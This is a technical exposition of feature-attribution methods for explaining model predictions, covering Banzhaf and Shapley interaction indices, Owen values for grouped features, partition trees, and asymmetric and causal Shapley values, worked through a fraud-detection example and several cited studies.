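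The reason can be seen by adding any two players i and j to any coalition T of the others. Together they contribute v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T), which can be split between them by letting either i or j join first. Averaging the two splits credits i with the mean of its contributions to T and to T ∪ {j}, and j with the mean of its contributions to T and to T ∪ {i}. Because the Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, averaging these credits over all T gives the two players' Banzhaf values. The argument fails for the Shapley value, which generally gives T and T ∪ {j} different weights.

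Under the Banzhaf value, merging three players can also change their total. L, P and V have separate values that add up to 26.25, but the merged login group scores 35. When L and P merge, the pair scores 17.5, and V's own value also rises to 17.5, because half of the coalitions that V can join now lack a substitute for it, compared with a quarter before. Merging V with the pair then gives 17.5 + 17.5 = 35. The axiom preserves the sum only for the two players that merge, so the values of the others can change. The amount's Banzhaf value falls from 36.25 to 32.5 after the first merger and to 25 after the second.

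The guarantee for words has the same limit. Suppose a word is worth 1 and its parts have no value unless all of them are present. With two parts, the Banzhaf values are ½ each and add up to 1, but with three parts they are ¼ each and add up to only ¾. So a program that divides words into three or more pieces can still change the total.

### Contribution and interaction

A group can score highly because its members are each useful or because they are useful together, and the merged game can give the same score in both cases. For example, three models might each have two features and v = 10 when both are present. In the first, each feature adds 5 whether or not the other is present. In the second, neither feature has any value without the other. In the third, either feature alone is enough to reach 10. The merged pair scores 10 in all three models.

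An *interaction index* measures the difference between the joint effect and the separate effects. For players i and j joining a coalition T, this difference is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

With no other players, it is 0 in the first model, 10 in the second and −10 in the third. A positive number means that the features reinforce each other, and a negative one that they overlap. Guillermo Owen proposed an index for pairs in larger games, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens later extended it to sets of any size. For a pair, this *Shapley interaction index* is the weighted average

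$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

With four players, the empty coalition and the coalition of both other players have a weight of ⅓ each, and the two coalitions of one other player have 1/6 each. The differences for L with P and for A with L are

| Others present | Weight | L with P | A with L |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓ | −20 | 30 |
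| first other player (A; P) | 1/6 | −50 | 0 |
| V | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| both | ⅓ | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the player outside the pair is A for L and P, and P for A and L. The index is −20/3 − 50/6 = −15 for L and P, and 30/3 = 10 for A and L. So the location mismatch and the foreign IP address overlap, while the amount and the location mismatch reinforce each other.

The weights are those of a game in which i and j are merged into one player, so the index can also be computed from Shapley values. It equals the merged pair's Shapley value, minus i's Shapley value in the game without j, minus j's Shapley value in the game without i. For L and P, all three values are 15, so the index is 15 − 15 − 15 = −15. For A and L, it is 46.67 − 30 − 6.67 = 10.

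Every pair of signals in the login group has an interaction of −15, so the group's 35 points do not come from its members reinforcing each other. In the merged game, the amount and the login group have an interaction of 30, the full bonus. Interactions also depend on the value function. If the model reads only A and P, and the three login signals always occur together, L and P have an interaction of −15 only under the conditional value function. Under the marginal value function, L never changes the output, so its interaction with any other signal is zero.

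Indices for sets of three or more are harder to interpret. The Shapley interaction index of L, P and V is +35, although the three signals are substitutes. Correcting for overlap pair by pair subtracts what all three share once for each pair, which is too often, and the index for the set of three adds back the excess. A positive index for a large set is therefore not evidence that its members work well together.

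Single scores and Shapley interaction indices together do not add up to the output, because the four Shapley values already sum to 60 and the six pairs add another −15. The SHAP software for tree models restores the total by subtracting half of each interaction from both players' scores. This leaves 17.5 for A and 19.17 for each login signal, with the interactions listed separately.

Other indices are defined so that their scores add up to the total. The *Shapley–Taylor index* (2020), by Kedar Dhamdhere, Ashish Agarwal and Mukund Sundararajan, has the analyst choose a maximum set size. It scores smaller sets by their effect when no other players are present, and sets of the maximum size by their interaction, averaged over the orders in which players join. With pairs as the maximum, A gets the 10 points it earns alone, each login signal gets 20, and the pairs together get −10. *Faith-Shap*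 (2023), by Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar, finds the scores that best reproduce the values of all coalitions. It uses weights related to those of the Shapley value and matches the full coalition's value exactly.

| Index | L with P | A with L | Sum of single scores and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | −15 | 10 | 45 |
| Banzhaf interaction | −17.5 | 7.5 | 32.5 |
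| Shapley–Taylor | −18.33 | 15 | 60 |
| Faith-Shap | −16 | 9 | 60 |

The first two rows use the ordinary Shapley and Banzhaf values as single scores. All four indices agree on which signals overlap and which reinforce each other, so the choice between them mainly affects the size of the effects. Patel and colleagues, who favour the Banzhaf interaction index, object that Shapley–Taylor scores depend on the maximum set size. If the output is c when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, each pair scores c/3 when the maximum is two but 0 when it is three, because the whole effect then goes to the set of three. This is consistent, but an analyst who looked only at pairs would miss the effect.

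### Groups on which the value functions agree

Merging can also remove the need to choose between the marginal and conditional value functions. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that the two merged games are identical if the groups are independent of each other, no matter how the features within each group depend on one another.

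If the groups are independent of one another, the absent features have the same distribution in the marginal and the conditional average whenever each group is either wholly known or wholly absent. This is always the case in the merged game, but the original game also includes coalitions that contain only part of a group, where the two distributions differ because the missing members depend on the known ones.

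In the fraud data, the amount is independent of the login signals, which always occur together. For the model that reads only A and P, the amount ranked second under the marginal value function and first under the conditional one. After the login signals are merged into one group, both value functions assign 25 to the amount and 35 to the group, whether the bank records one, three or ten login signals.

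Adding up single scores does not have the same effect, even if the groups are independent. Miroshnikov and colleagues use the model f = X₂X₃, where all features have mean zero and X₃ is independent of the other two. If X₁ is an exact copy of X₂, and X₂ = 2 and X₃ = 3, the output is 6. The scores of the group {X₁, X₂} and of X₃ are then

| Method | {X₁, X₂} | X₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of single scores, marginal | 3 | 3 |
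| Sum of single scores, conditional | 2 | 4 |
| Merged game, either value function | 3 | 3 |

All of these methods agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Each group's score is then the value of its function minus that function's average. The fraud example would be such a model without the bonus for combining the two kinds of evidence, and the login signals would score 20 with or without merging.

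Agreement between the value functions is useful in practice to Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the American lender Discover Financial Services. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants which attributes contributed to the decision, and they retrain their models regularly. Two models can make the same predictions on real data while using different copies of the same information. If a retrained fraud model used V instead of P, the marginal value function would move all 35 points from P to V, but the login group's total would stay at 35.

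The result depends on finding groups that are at least approximately independent. Miroshnikov and colleagues form them using the maximal information coefficient, a measure of dependence that is 0 only for independent features and also detects nonlinear relationships. Their algorithm repeatedly merges the most strongly dependent groups until the dependence between the remaining groups is below a threshold. They tested it on seven simulated features. Three were noisy functions of a fourth (its square, its sine and half its value), two formed a noisy circle, and the last was independent. The algorithm recovered these three groups. The same procedure with ordinary correlation produced six groups, joining only the fourth feature and the feature based on half its value.

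The analyst still chooses the threshold, and changing it can change the partition and every score. A group built from statistical dependence may also mean little to the explanation's reader. If thieves usually make large payments, the amount depends on the login signals, and an algorithm might merge all four into one group with a score of 60. This would make the value functions agree perfectly but leave the explanation useless. The bank would do better to keep the amount separate and report which value function it used.

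### Video, question and answers

When a model takes several kinds of input, its features fall into obvious groups. Vision-language models, for example, can answer multiple-choice questions about a video. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) measures how much the video, the question and the answer options contribute in six such models, using 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets.

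Pollard and Wray treated each video frame and each word, number or punctuation mark as a player. They removed a frame by setting its pixels to zero and a word by replacing it with a blank. The value function was the model's score for the letter of the correct answer. They estimated each player's Shapley value from 5,000 coalitions and took its absolute value, so features that pushed the model away from the correct answer also counted as contributions. They then calculated two sets of shares. The first uses the sum of the absolute values for each kind of input. The second uses the average per feature, because an input with many features could otherwise get a large total from many tiny values.

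VideoLLaMA3, the newest of the six models, received 180 frames for each question. In EgoSchema, a dataset of three-minute first-person videos, the sampled questions averaged 24 words, and the answer options for each question averaged about 109 words in total.

| Measure for VideoLLaMA3 on EgoSchema | Video | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of summed scores | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Share of average score per feature | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
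| Accuracy lost when the whole input is masked | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The video ranks above the question by summed scores and below it by average scores. Pollard and Wray present their method as independent of the length of each input, but averaging does not achieve this when features overlap. The fraud example has the same problem if the bank records more copies of the login evidence:

| Number of login signals | Login share of summed scores | Login share of average scores | Login share in the merged game |
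|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 3 | 46% | 22% | 58% |
| 10 | 38% | 6% | 58% |

Averaging makes the score depend even more on the number of signals, because it divides a total that redundancy has already reduced. Neighbouring video frames often show nearly the same thing, so one frame can have a tiny score even if the model relies heavily on the video. The low average can help someone decide whether to send the model fewer frames, but it is weak evidence for Pollard and Wray's conclusion that models underuse video as a whole.

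Summed scores are biased in the opposite direction. Ignoring the signs keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling, so noise in the estimates can inflate the total for an input with 180 features.

The last row of the first table comes closest to a merged game. Pollard and Wray masked each whole input in turn and measured the change in accuracy, which gives the leave-one-out scores of a three-player game. VideoLLaMA3 answered 70 per cent of the EgoSchema questions correctly with all three inputs, 64 per cent without the question, 44 per cent without the video and 22 per cent, about the same as guessing, without the answer options.

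A set-based Shapley value for this game needs the accuracy for all eight combinations of the three inputs. Pollard and Wray report five, leaving out those with only one input, but these five are almost enough to rank the video against the question. In a three-player game, the difference between two players' Shapley values is half the difference between their scores with the third player, plus half the difference between their scores alone. The model's accuracy is 64 per cent with the video and answer options, and 44 per cent with the question and answer options. The question could therefore rank above the video only if accuracy with the question alone were more than 20 percentage points higher than with the video alone. This is very unlikely, because without the options the model's accuracy is close to chance even when it has both the video and the question.

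The merged game therefore almost certainly ranks the answers first, the video second and the question third, as the summed scores do. However, the sample is small, and the 6 points lost without the question are three questions out of 50. The merged game could also give a different ranking if its value function were the model's score for the correct letter instead of accuracy.

LLaVA-Video, another of the six models, shows more clearly how average scores can mislead. On EgoSchema, the question's share is 0.36 and the video's is 0.16. Yet masking the video lowers accuracy from 72 to 46 per cent, while masking the question raises it to 76. Pollard and Wray infer from results like this that multiple-choice tests often require a model only to match a video to the most plausible answer. The masking results support that inference without Shapley values.

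They also made the tests harder by adding wrong answers taken from other questions. As the number of added options rose from 5 to 20, the average score of the answer features fell, and the average scores of the video and question features rose. Longer answer lists divide the credit among more features, so some of this change would occur even if the model used the inputs exactly as before. Masking whole inputs again gives better evidence, but the results are mixed. With ten added options, masking the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema by 40 points, up from 26. On LVBench, a dataset of videos about an hour long, the drop shrank from 20 points to 15.

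## Crediting each feature within a known group: the Owen value

The merged game gives the three login signals a joint score of 35 but no individual scores. A bank that pays separately for its location check, its IP database and its VPN lookup may also want to know how those 35 points divide among them. The three signals form an *evidence channel*, a set of features that carry information about the same thing, here the circumstances of one login. In 1977 Guillermo Owen published a rule for games whose players belong to known groups. It first divides the output among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members.

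### Orders in which groups arrive whole

The Shapley value averages over every order in which the players can join, whereas the Owen value uses only the orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. With the groups {A} and {L, P, V}, the amount (A) must come first or last, which leaves 12 of the 24 orders. A adds 10 points in the six orders where it comes first and 40 in the six where it comes last, so its Owen value is 25. The earliest login signal adds 20 if the login group comes first and 50 if it follows the amount, an average of 35. L, P and V are equally likely to be the earliest, so each gets a third of that, 11.67.

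In the 12 excluded orders, A arrives between two login signals and adds 40 points. Leaving these orders out lowers A's score from its Shapley value of 32.5 to 25 and raises each login signal's score from 9.17 to 11.67.

As a formula, let G be the group that contains player i, and let m be the number of groups in the partition 𝒫. The Owen value of i is

$$\omega_i(v) = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal P \setminus \{G\}} \; \sum_{K \subseteq G \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{|K|!\,(|G|-|K|-1)!}{|G|!} \left[ v(Q \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(Q \cup K) \right]$$

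where Q contains all the members of the groups in T. The first fraction is the share of group orders in which exactly the groups in T precede G. The second is the share of orders within G in which exactly the members of K precede i. L contributes something only when K is empty, so its score is ½ × ⅓ × 20 + ½ × ⅓ × 50 = 11.67.

If every group has a single member, the second fraction is always 1 and the Owen value equals the Shapley value. The two values are also equal if all players belong to one group, because the first fraction is then 1.

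### Why the members' scores add up to the group's score

The login signals' Owen values sum to 35, the login group's score in the merged game. This equality holds for every game and every partition. When the members of a group join one after another, their contributions add up to what the whole group would contribute at that point. In the order A, P, L, V, for example, the login signals add 50, 0 and 0, and the merged group would add 50. Averaging over the permitted orders preserves the equality. Plain Shapley values lack this property because outsiders can join between members, so the average gives too little weight to orders in which the amount comes before all the login signals.

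A two-step calculation gives the same result. For each subset K of a group G, let w(K) be K's Shapley value in the merged game when K replaces G and the group's other members are absent. A member's Owen value is its Shapley value in the game w. Any one login signal has the same effect as all three, so w is 35 for every non-empty subset, and each signal gets a third of that. Because the Shapley value is efficient, the members' scores add up to w(G), the group's score.

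*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses this property for models of networks whose links appear as events over time. Each event is a group, and its features are the members. An analyst can therefore score each event, then split that score among its features without changing the total.

The property also prevents a channel from losing credit to other channels when it gains interchangeable features, as can happen with plain Shapley values. If the bank recorded ten interchangeable login signals instead of three, the amount's Shapley value would rise from 32.5 to 37.3, but its Owen value would stay at 25. The ten signals would have Owen values of 3.5 each, because adding copies still dilutes the scores inside the channel.

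The split inside a channel can depend on the value function even when the channel's total does not. If the login signals always occur together, then for the model that uses only the amount and the foreign IP address (P), the login channel gets 35 points under both the marginal and the conditional value function. The conditional function gives each login signal 11.67 points, while the marginal function gives all 35 to P. Someone deciding which data feed to cancel therefore still has to choose between the two functions.

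### Equal players with unequal scores

Grouping costs the Owen value one of the four Shapley axioms, symmetry. Naudot and colleagues prove this with a majority game in which v is 1 for any coalition of at least two of the three players and 0 otherwise. The players are interchangeable, and each has a Shapley value of ⅓. With the groups {1, 2} and {3}, four orders remain:

| Order | Player who raises v from 0 to 1 |
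|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 |

Players 1 and 2 get ½ each, and player 3 gets 0. Player 3 would be decisive in the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1, but these split the pair.

The zero makes sense for shareholders, because if two of three equal shareholders always vote together, the third can never change the outcome. It can also make sense for features. Suppose a simpler fraud model flags a payment when at least two of three signals are present, and L and P come from a single lookup service that either works or fails. If the service works, L and P are enough to flag the payment without A, and if it fails, A alone is not enough. A therefore never changes the result, although the model treats all three signals alike.

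The justification no longer holds if L and P can fail separately. A then decides the outcome whenever exactly one of them is missing, but you can't see this from A's score of zero. L and P may still fail separately even if we call them "one channel" because they both describe a login.

The Owen value does not always keep groups whole, either. To score player 1, it uses the step from {3} to {1, 3}, which includes only one member of the pair. It never uses the step from {1} to {1, 3} to score player 3, so the coalition {1, 3} counts towards player 1's credit but not player 3's. This is a reasonable convention for dividing a group's total among its members, but it does not correspond to any single account of which signals might be missing.

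The loss of symmetry is intended when players outside the group deal with it as a single unit; otherwise it is an artefact of the partition. A developer can also use it to make a feature look harmless. In the majority game, for example, grouping the other two players gives player 3 a score of zero. An auditor should therefore ask for the reason behind a partition and, ideally, ensure that it is chosen before anyone computes the scores.

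### When grouping changes the ranking

In the fraud example, the amount ranks above each login signal under both indices, but adding a fifth signal can make the two rankings differ. Suppose the model also adds 10 points when a payment is made at an odd hour, whatever the other signals, and the odd hour forms its own group. Its score is 10 under either index, and the other scores stay the same. The odd hour then ranks above each login signal under the Shapley value (10 to 9.17) but below each of them under the Owen value (10 to 11.67).

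Naudot and colleagues show such a change with a small disease classifier. Its features are symptoms such as fever, cough, headache, muscle ache, sore throat and fatigue. v(S) is the predicted probability of one disease when exactly the symptoms in S are present. Some symptoms raise the probability on their own, while others matter mainly in combination, and the Shapley and Owen values rank the symptoms differently.

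The fraud example uses synthetic data and a simple classifier that predicts several types of fraud from signals that include an odd hour. For account takeover, the three login signals form a group. This grouping changes how much credit the signals receive. Merging the three into one player keeps the group's contribution but removes their individual scores.

Based on this comparison, they suggest an ordinary single-player index for analysts who want to know which individual signals the model is most sensitive to, and the Owen value for those who want individual scores that reflect the evidence channels. A merged game is enough for analysts who need only the channel's total.

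The two illustrations, like the odd-hour calculation, show that the choice of index can matter. Neither involves users, so they do not show that fraud analysts or doctors make better decisions with Owen values. They also do not show how often rankings change in models trained on real data.

### Other rules for known groups

The Owen value applies the Shapley rule both between groups and within them. Other indices replace one or both of these steps.

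The *Banzhaf–Owen value* gives every coalition of other groups equal weight, and also every subset of the player's own group:

$$\frac{1}{2^{m-1}} \cdot \frac{1}{2^{|G|-1}}$$

This gives each login signal ½ × ¼ × 20 + ½ × ¼ × 50 = 8.75 points, the same as its ordinary Banzhaf value, because the only player outside the group forms a group by itself. The three scores add up to 26.25 instead of 35. The *symmetric Banzhaf value*, which José María Alonso-Meijide and Gloria Fiestras-Janeiro introduced, brings the sum back to 35 by using Banzhaf weights between groups and Shapley weights within them. With two groups it equals the Owen value, because the Shapley and Banzhaf weights are then the same. With three or more groups, the group scores may not add up to the output.

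Yoshio Kamijo's *two-step Shapley value* gives a member what it would earn if its group were the only one, plus an equal share of whatever the group gains by playing with others:

$$\tau_i(v) = \phi_i(v_G) + \frac{\phi_G(v^{\mathcal P}) - v(G)}{|G|}$$

Here v_G is the game restricted to the members of G. The login group is worth 20 on its own and scores 35 in the merged game, so it gains 15. Each signal gets 6.67 from the 20 points and 5 from the gain, for a total of 11.67.

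Equal sharing matters when the group's members contribute differently. In the model that reads only A and P, with the marginal value function, P alone accounts for the login group's 20 points. The gain of 15 also depends entirely on P, but Kamijo's rule gives L and V a third of it each.

| Index | L, P, V each, in the fraud example | P, if the model reads only A and P | L and V each, if the model reads only A and P |
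|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 11.67 | 35 | 0 |
| Banzhaf–Owen | 8.75 | 35 | 0 |
| Symmetric Banzhaf | 11.67 | 35 | 0 |
| Two-step Shapley | 11.67 | 25 | 5 |

All four indices assign 25 points to the amount in both cases. Only the two-step Shapley value credits features the model never uses, which violates the null player axiom. Equal sharing may be fair among members of a union who bargain together, but it is hard to defend in an explanation of what a model does.

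The rule takes less computation than the Owen value. Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that an analyst can compute the merged game's scores once and reuse them for every feature, whereas the Owen value requires evaluating each subset of a group with each set of other groups. If the groups are too large to evaluate every combination, the analyst can estimate the Owen value from random samples. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) do this in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*. Each sample combines a set of other groups, a subset of the feature's own group, and a case from the data to fill in the absent features.

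### Groups within groups

Channels can contain smaller channels. For example, the bank might pair the location mismatch with the foreign IP address within the login group. A *partition tree* records this nesting. Its root contains all the players, each branching divides a group into smaller ones, and its leaves are single players.

The Owen value extends to trees by using only the joining orders that keep every group together at every level. The login group still gets 35 points. Within that group, the pair {L, P} and the VPN signal are equally likely to come first, so each gets 17.5, and L and P get 8.75 each. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the underlying rule is efficient, the smaller groups' scores at every branching add up to the score of the group they came from.

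V now scores twice as much as L or P, although the model treats the three alike. The difference is defensible if the pairing describes how the signals arrive or fail. But many tools use binary trees, which split every group in two. A binary tree cannot treat three interchangeable signals equally, because it has to pair two of them and leave the third on its own.

SHAP's partition explainer works down such a binary tree and computes Owen values. For tabular data, it can build the tree by clustering correlated features. For text, it joins neighbouring words into progressively longer passages, and for images, it repeatedly splits the picture in half. Its main advantage is speed, because scoring one feature exactly only requires considering whether the neighbouring branch at each level of the tree is present or absent. With 50 features, a balanced tree has at most six levels, which gives at most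 2⁶ = 64 combinations, compared with 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) for the ordinary Shapley value.

Straight cuts can split an object across branches, and the scores then depend partly on where the cuts fall. *ShapBPT* (2026) addresses this by fitting a binary tree to the content of each image. It spreads the contribution of each undivided region equally over its pixels. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) also uses several levels, from coarse groupings based on meaning down to single pixels. A tree that follows object outlines should give more readable groups, but the outlines come from the image, not from how the model uses it. If a classifier recognises a cow by the grass around it, or by a texture that the cow shares with the ground, a tree based on objects may divide the evidence in the wrong place.

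The sentences in a language model's prompt can be grouped similarly, into instructions, a document and a question. The sentences in the document would then share the document's score. Repeating a fact in several of these sentences would not shift credit to the question, as long as the repetition did not change the model's outputs.

### Choosing the partition

The bank could group its signals by meaning, by source or by measured dependence. Grouping by meaning puts L, P and V together because they all describe a login. Grouping by source gives {A, L} and {P, V} if the bank buys P and V from a supplier. Grouping by dependence puts signals in the same group if they vary together in the data.

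These partitions give different Owen values for the same payment:

| Partition | A | L | P | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups, or one group of all four | 32.5 | 9.17 | 9.17 | 9.17 |
| {A}, {L, P, V} | 25 | 11.67 | 11.67 | 11.67 |
| {A}, {L, P}, {V} | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| {A, L}, {P, V} | 32.5 | 17.5 | 5 | 5 |

The bottom row shows how a partition can mislead when it does not fit the question. The joint score of 10 for P and V is relevant to a decision about the supplier's contract. But if an analyst uses the same partition to compare login signals, the location mismatch (L) appears to matter three and a half times as much as the foreign IP address (P). L gets extra credit because it shares a group with the amount, which it reinforces, while P shares a group with V, its substitute.

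An analyst can't detect the mistake from the scores alone. Those in the bottom row add up to 60, and each group's scores add up to its score in the merged game, as they would for any partition. Comparing them with the plain Shapley values is more informative, because those are equal for L, P and V, so any difference between the three in another row must come from the partition. An analyst with two or three reasonable partitions can also compute the scores for each, and should not rely on a ranking that holds for only one.

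A partition based on meaning is usually the easiest to explain to a customer, but two people may draw its boundaries differently. A partition based on source has clearer boundaries and suits decisions about suppliers or outages. A partition based on measured dependence requires less judgement about what the features mean, but the analyst still has to choose a measure and a threshold. None of the three shows whether one feature causes another, such as whether a VPN produced the foreign IP address or the two merely occurred together.

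Miroshnikov and colleagues build a partition tree from the measured dependence between features. The distance between two features is 1 minus their maximal information coefficient, so it is 0 for features with a noiseless relationship and 1 for independent ones. Cutting the tree at a chosen height, 0.7 in their test with seven simulated features, gives a partition. If the measure misses a relationship, as ordinary correlation did in that test, related features end up in separate groups, and the marginal and conditional totals may no longer agree.

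If a lenient threshold puts every feature in one group, the Owen values equal the plain Shapley values. The analyst still gets individual scores, unlike in the merged game, but the grouping doesn't affect them.

### Experiments with dependence-based groups

Part of the case for measured dependence comes from experiments by Miroshnikov and colleagues, who compared models that make nearly the same predictions. They simulated two features, X₁ and X₂, that depend closely on a hidden quantity, and a third, X₃, that is independent of them. The outcome was 3X₂X₃ plus a little noise. A model can use X₁ in place of X₂ and predict almost as well.

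In their first experiment, they trained two models on the same 25,000 cases, one with XGBoost and one with another gradient-boosting method. The root mean square difference between the models' predictions was about 0.09 over the cases. The marginal Shapley values differed by about twice as much, 0.181 for X₁ and 0.186 for X₂, because the XGBoost model barely used X₁ while the other model relied on it heavily. When they merged X₁ and X₂ into one player, the difference for the pair was only 0.052.

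Their second experiment used XGBoost throughout but varied the noise in X₁ and X₂ across five training sets. They compared each trained model with the true formula, which does not use X₁. All the figures below are root-mean-square differences from that formula:

| Noise variance in X₁ and X₂ | Predictions | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ | Score of the merged pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.038 |
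| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.032 |
| 0.0025 | 0.056 | 0.284 | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.214 | 0.228 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.027 |

The predictions are about equally accurate in every row, but the individual scores become less reliable as the two features become closer substitutes. Under the true formula, the score of X₂ has a root mean square of about 0.69 and the score of X₁ is zero. A difference of 0.674 for X₁ therefore means that, without noise, the trained model gave X₁ nearly all the credit that the formula gives X₂. An even split would have produced differences of about 0.34, as in the second row, although Miroshnikov and colleagues describe this model as treating the two features similarly.

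These results support grouping X₁ and X₂, but not dividing the group's score between them again. The stable figures in the last column are Shapley values of the merged game. The Owen values of X₁ and X₂ would add up to the same stable total, but the division would still depend on which feature the model used. For a model that uses only X₁ and X₃, X₁ gets half of the output under the Owen value, as it does under the Shapley value. The Owen values in the first row would be about as far from the true formula as the Shapley values are. Miroshnikov and colleagues' guarantee that a single feature's marginal score is stable applies only if the features in its group are independent of each other or it is the group's only member. Groups that an analyst forms because their members are dependent rarely satisfy this.

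A lender that retrains its models regularly can therefore rely on the channel totals more than on the scores within each channel. The conditional value function would make the individual scores more stable too, but it would credit features that the model ignores.

The simulated dependence was extreme by design. Miroshnikov and colleagues also used real data on credit-card clients, some of whom had defaulted on a payment. They removed sex, marital status and age, and trained a model on the remaining 20 features of 27,000 clients. These features were less dependent than those in the simulations, and they report that models still differed in how they distributed credit, but less drastically. They used Kamijo's two-step Shapley value for the individual scores and varied the partition by cutting the dependence tree at different heights. This index may explain part of the stability they report,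 because it shares a group's gain equally among its members, whether or not the model uses them.

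## Channels as causal paths between features

When a customer switches on a VPN, the bank may see a foreign IP address as a result. The VPN signal (V) can then influence the fraud score through the IP address (P), even if the model reads only P. Such a causal path is also called a channel, but it has a direction, unlike a group of signals that carry similar evidence. A partition that groups V with P would be the same if P caused V or if something else caused both.

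The direction of causation can determine which feature gets the credit. In the copy example, where the model reads only X₂ and X₁ always equals it, the marginal value function gives X₁ a Shapley value of 0 and X₂ a value of 10, while the conditional one gives each feature 5. Suppose X₁ causes X₂, so that changing X₁ also changes X₂, but changing X₂ does not change X₁.

### Causes before effects

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep the conditional value function but use a random-order value that allows only orders in which known causes join before their effects, each equally likely. In the copy example, the only allowed order is X₁ followed by X₂. X₁ raises the expected output from 0 to 10 and X₂ then adds nothing, so their scores are 10 and 0. The index deliberately gives up symmetry, which would require equal scores because the two features are interchangeable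 in the conditional game.

Each of the three splits answers a different question:

| X₁ | X₂ | Index | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Shapley, marginal | Which input does the model read? |
| 5 | 5 | Shapley, conditional | How much does each input reveal about the output, if either could be learned first? |
| 10 | 0 | Asymmetric Shapley, conditional | How much does the cause already account for, and what does its effect add? |

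The last question makes more sense when the effect also varies independently of its cause. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts bike rentals from the temperature, which depends on the season. Suppose the average temperature is 10 degrees over the whole year, 15 in autumn and 5 in winter, and each degree adds 10 rentals. The model then predicts 30 more rentals than average for a 13-degree day in either season, and the marginal Shapley value attributes all 30 to the temperature. For the winter day, the asymmetric Shapley value attributes −50 to the season and +80 to the temperature, because 13 degrees is unusually warm for winter. The same temperature is rather cold for autumn, so the autumn day gets +50 for the season and −20 for the temperature.

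In the fraud example, suppose the VPN (V) causes both the location mismatch (L) and the foreign IP address (P), and the table in the first section uses the conditional value function. V must then join before L and P, which leaves 8 of the 24 orders. V is always the earliest login signal, so it gets all 27.5 points that the three signals used to share, and the amount (A) keeps its 32.5. If the bank also requires the login signals to join consecutively, as the Owen value does, 7.5 points move from A to V, leaving A with 25 and V with 35.

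An analyst can also reverse the rule and let effects join before their causes, which favours immediate causes over root causes. In the copy example, this gives 0 and 10. Either way, the analyst needs to know only some of the causal relations, because features with no known order can join in any order.

Frye and colleagues tested the index on census data, with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to precede the eight other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 per cent of the model's accuracy, because it predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours. Some of this predictive power is nearly true by definition, since "husband" is a possible value of the relationship feature.

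### Observing a value or setting it

The conditional value function treats X₁ = 10 as evidence about X₂ whatever the reason for their association. Heskes and colleagues instead ask what would happen if someone set the features in S to their values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right]$$

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and represents setting a feature to a value, which changes its effects but not its causes. Using these interventions to compute a Shapley value gives the *causal Shapley value*. An analyst can compute it over all feature orders or only over those that place causes before their effects.

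Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that produce identical data. For the copy example, their formulas give these scores for X₁ and X₂:

| Why X₁ and X₂ agree | Marginal | Conditional, all orders | Conditional, causes first | Causal, all orders | Causal, causes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
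| A hidden factor causes both | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Each causes the other | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

The third row gives the best reason to change the value function as well as the orders. With a hidden common cause, neither feature precedes the other, so the asymmetric index reverts to the even split and gives X₁ 5 points, although changing X₁ would affect neither X₂ nor the output.

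In the first row, X₁ can still receive either 5 or 10 under the causal value function. Averaging over all orders includes the case in which someone sets X₂ directly, before anything is known about X₁. Heskes and colleagues think the choice should depend on the context. They cite some theories that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which favours the average, and others that people trace a chain of events back to its root.

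*shapr* (2025) computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values. The user groups features that have no known order between them, then draws arrows between the groups. The result is a partition of the features with directions added. For causal Shapley values, the user must also declare which groups have a hidden common cause.

### Scoring the arrows

Any index that gives each feature one score and keeps the total at 10 must divide those 10 points between X₁ and X₂, although all 10 pass through both. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this by scoring the edges (arrows) of the causal graph, including those from features to the model's output.

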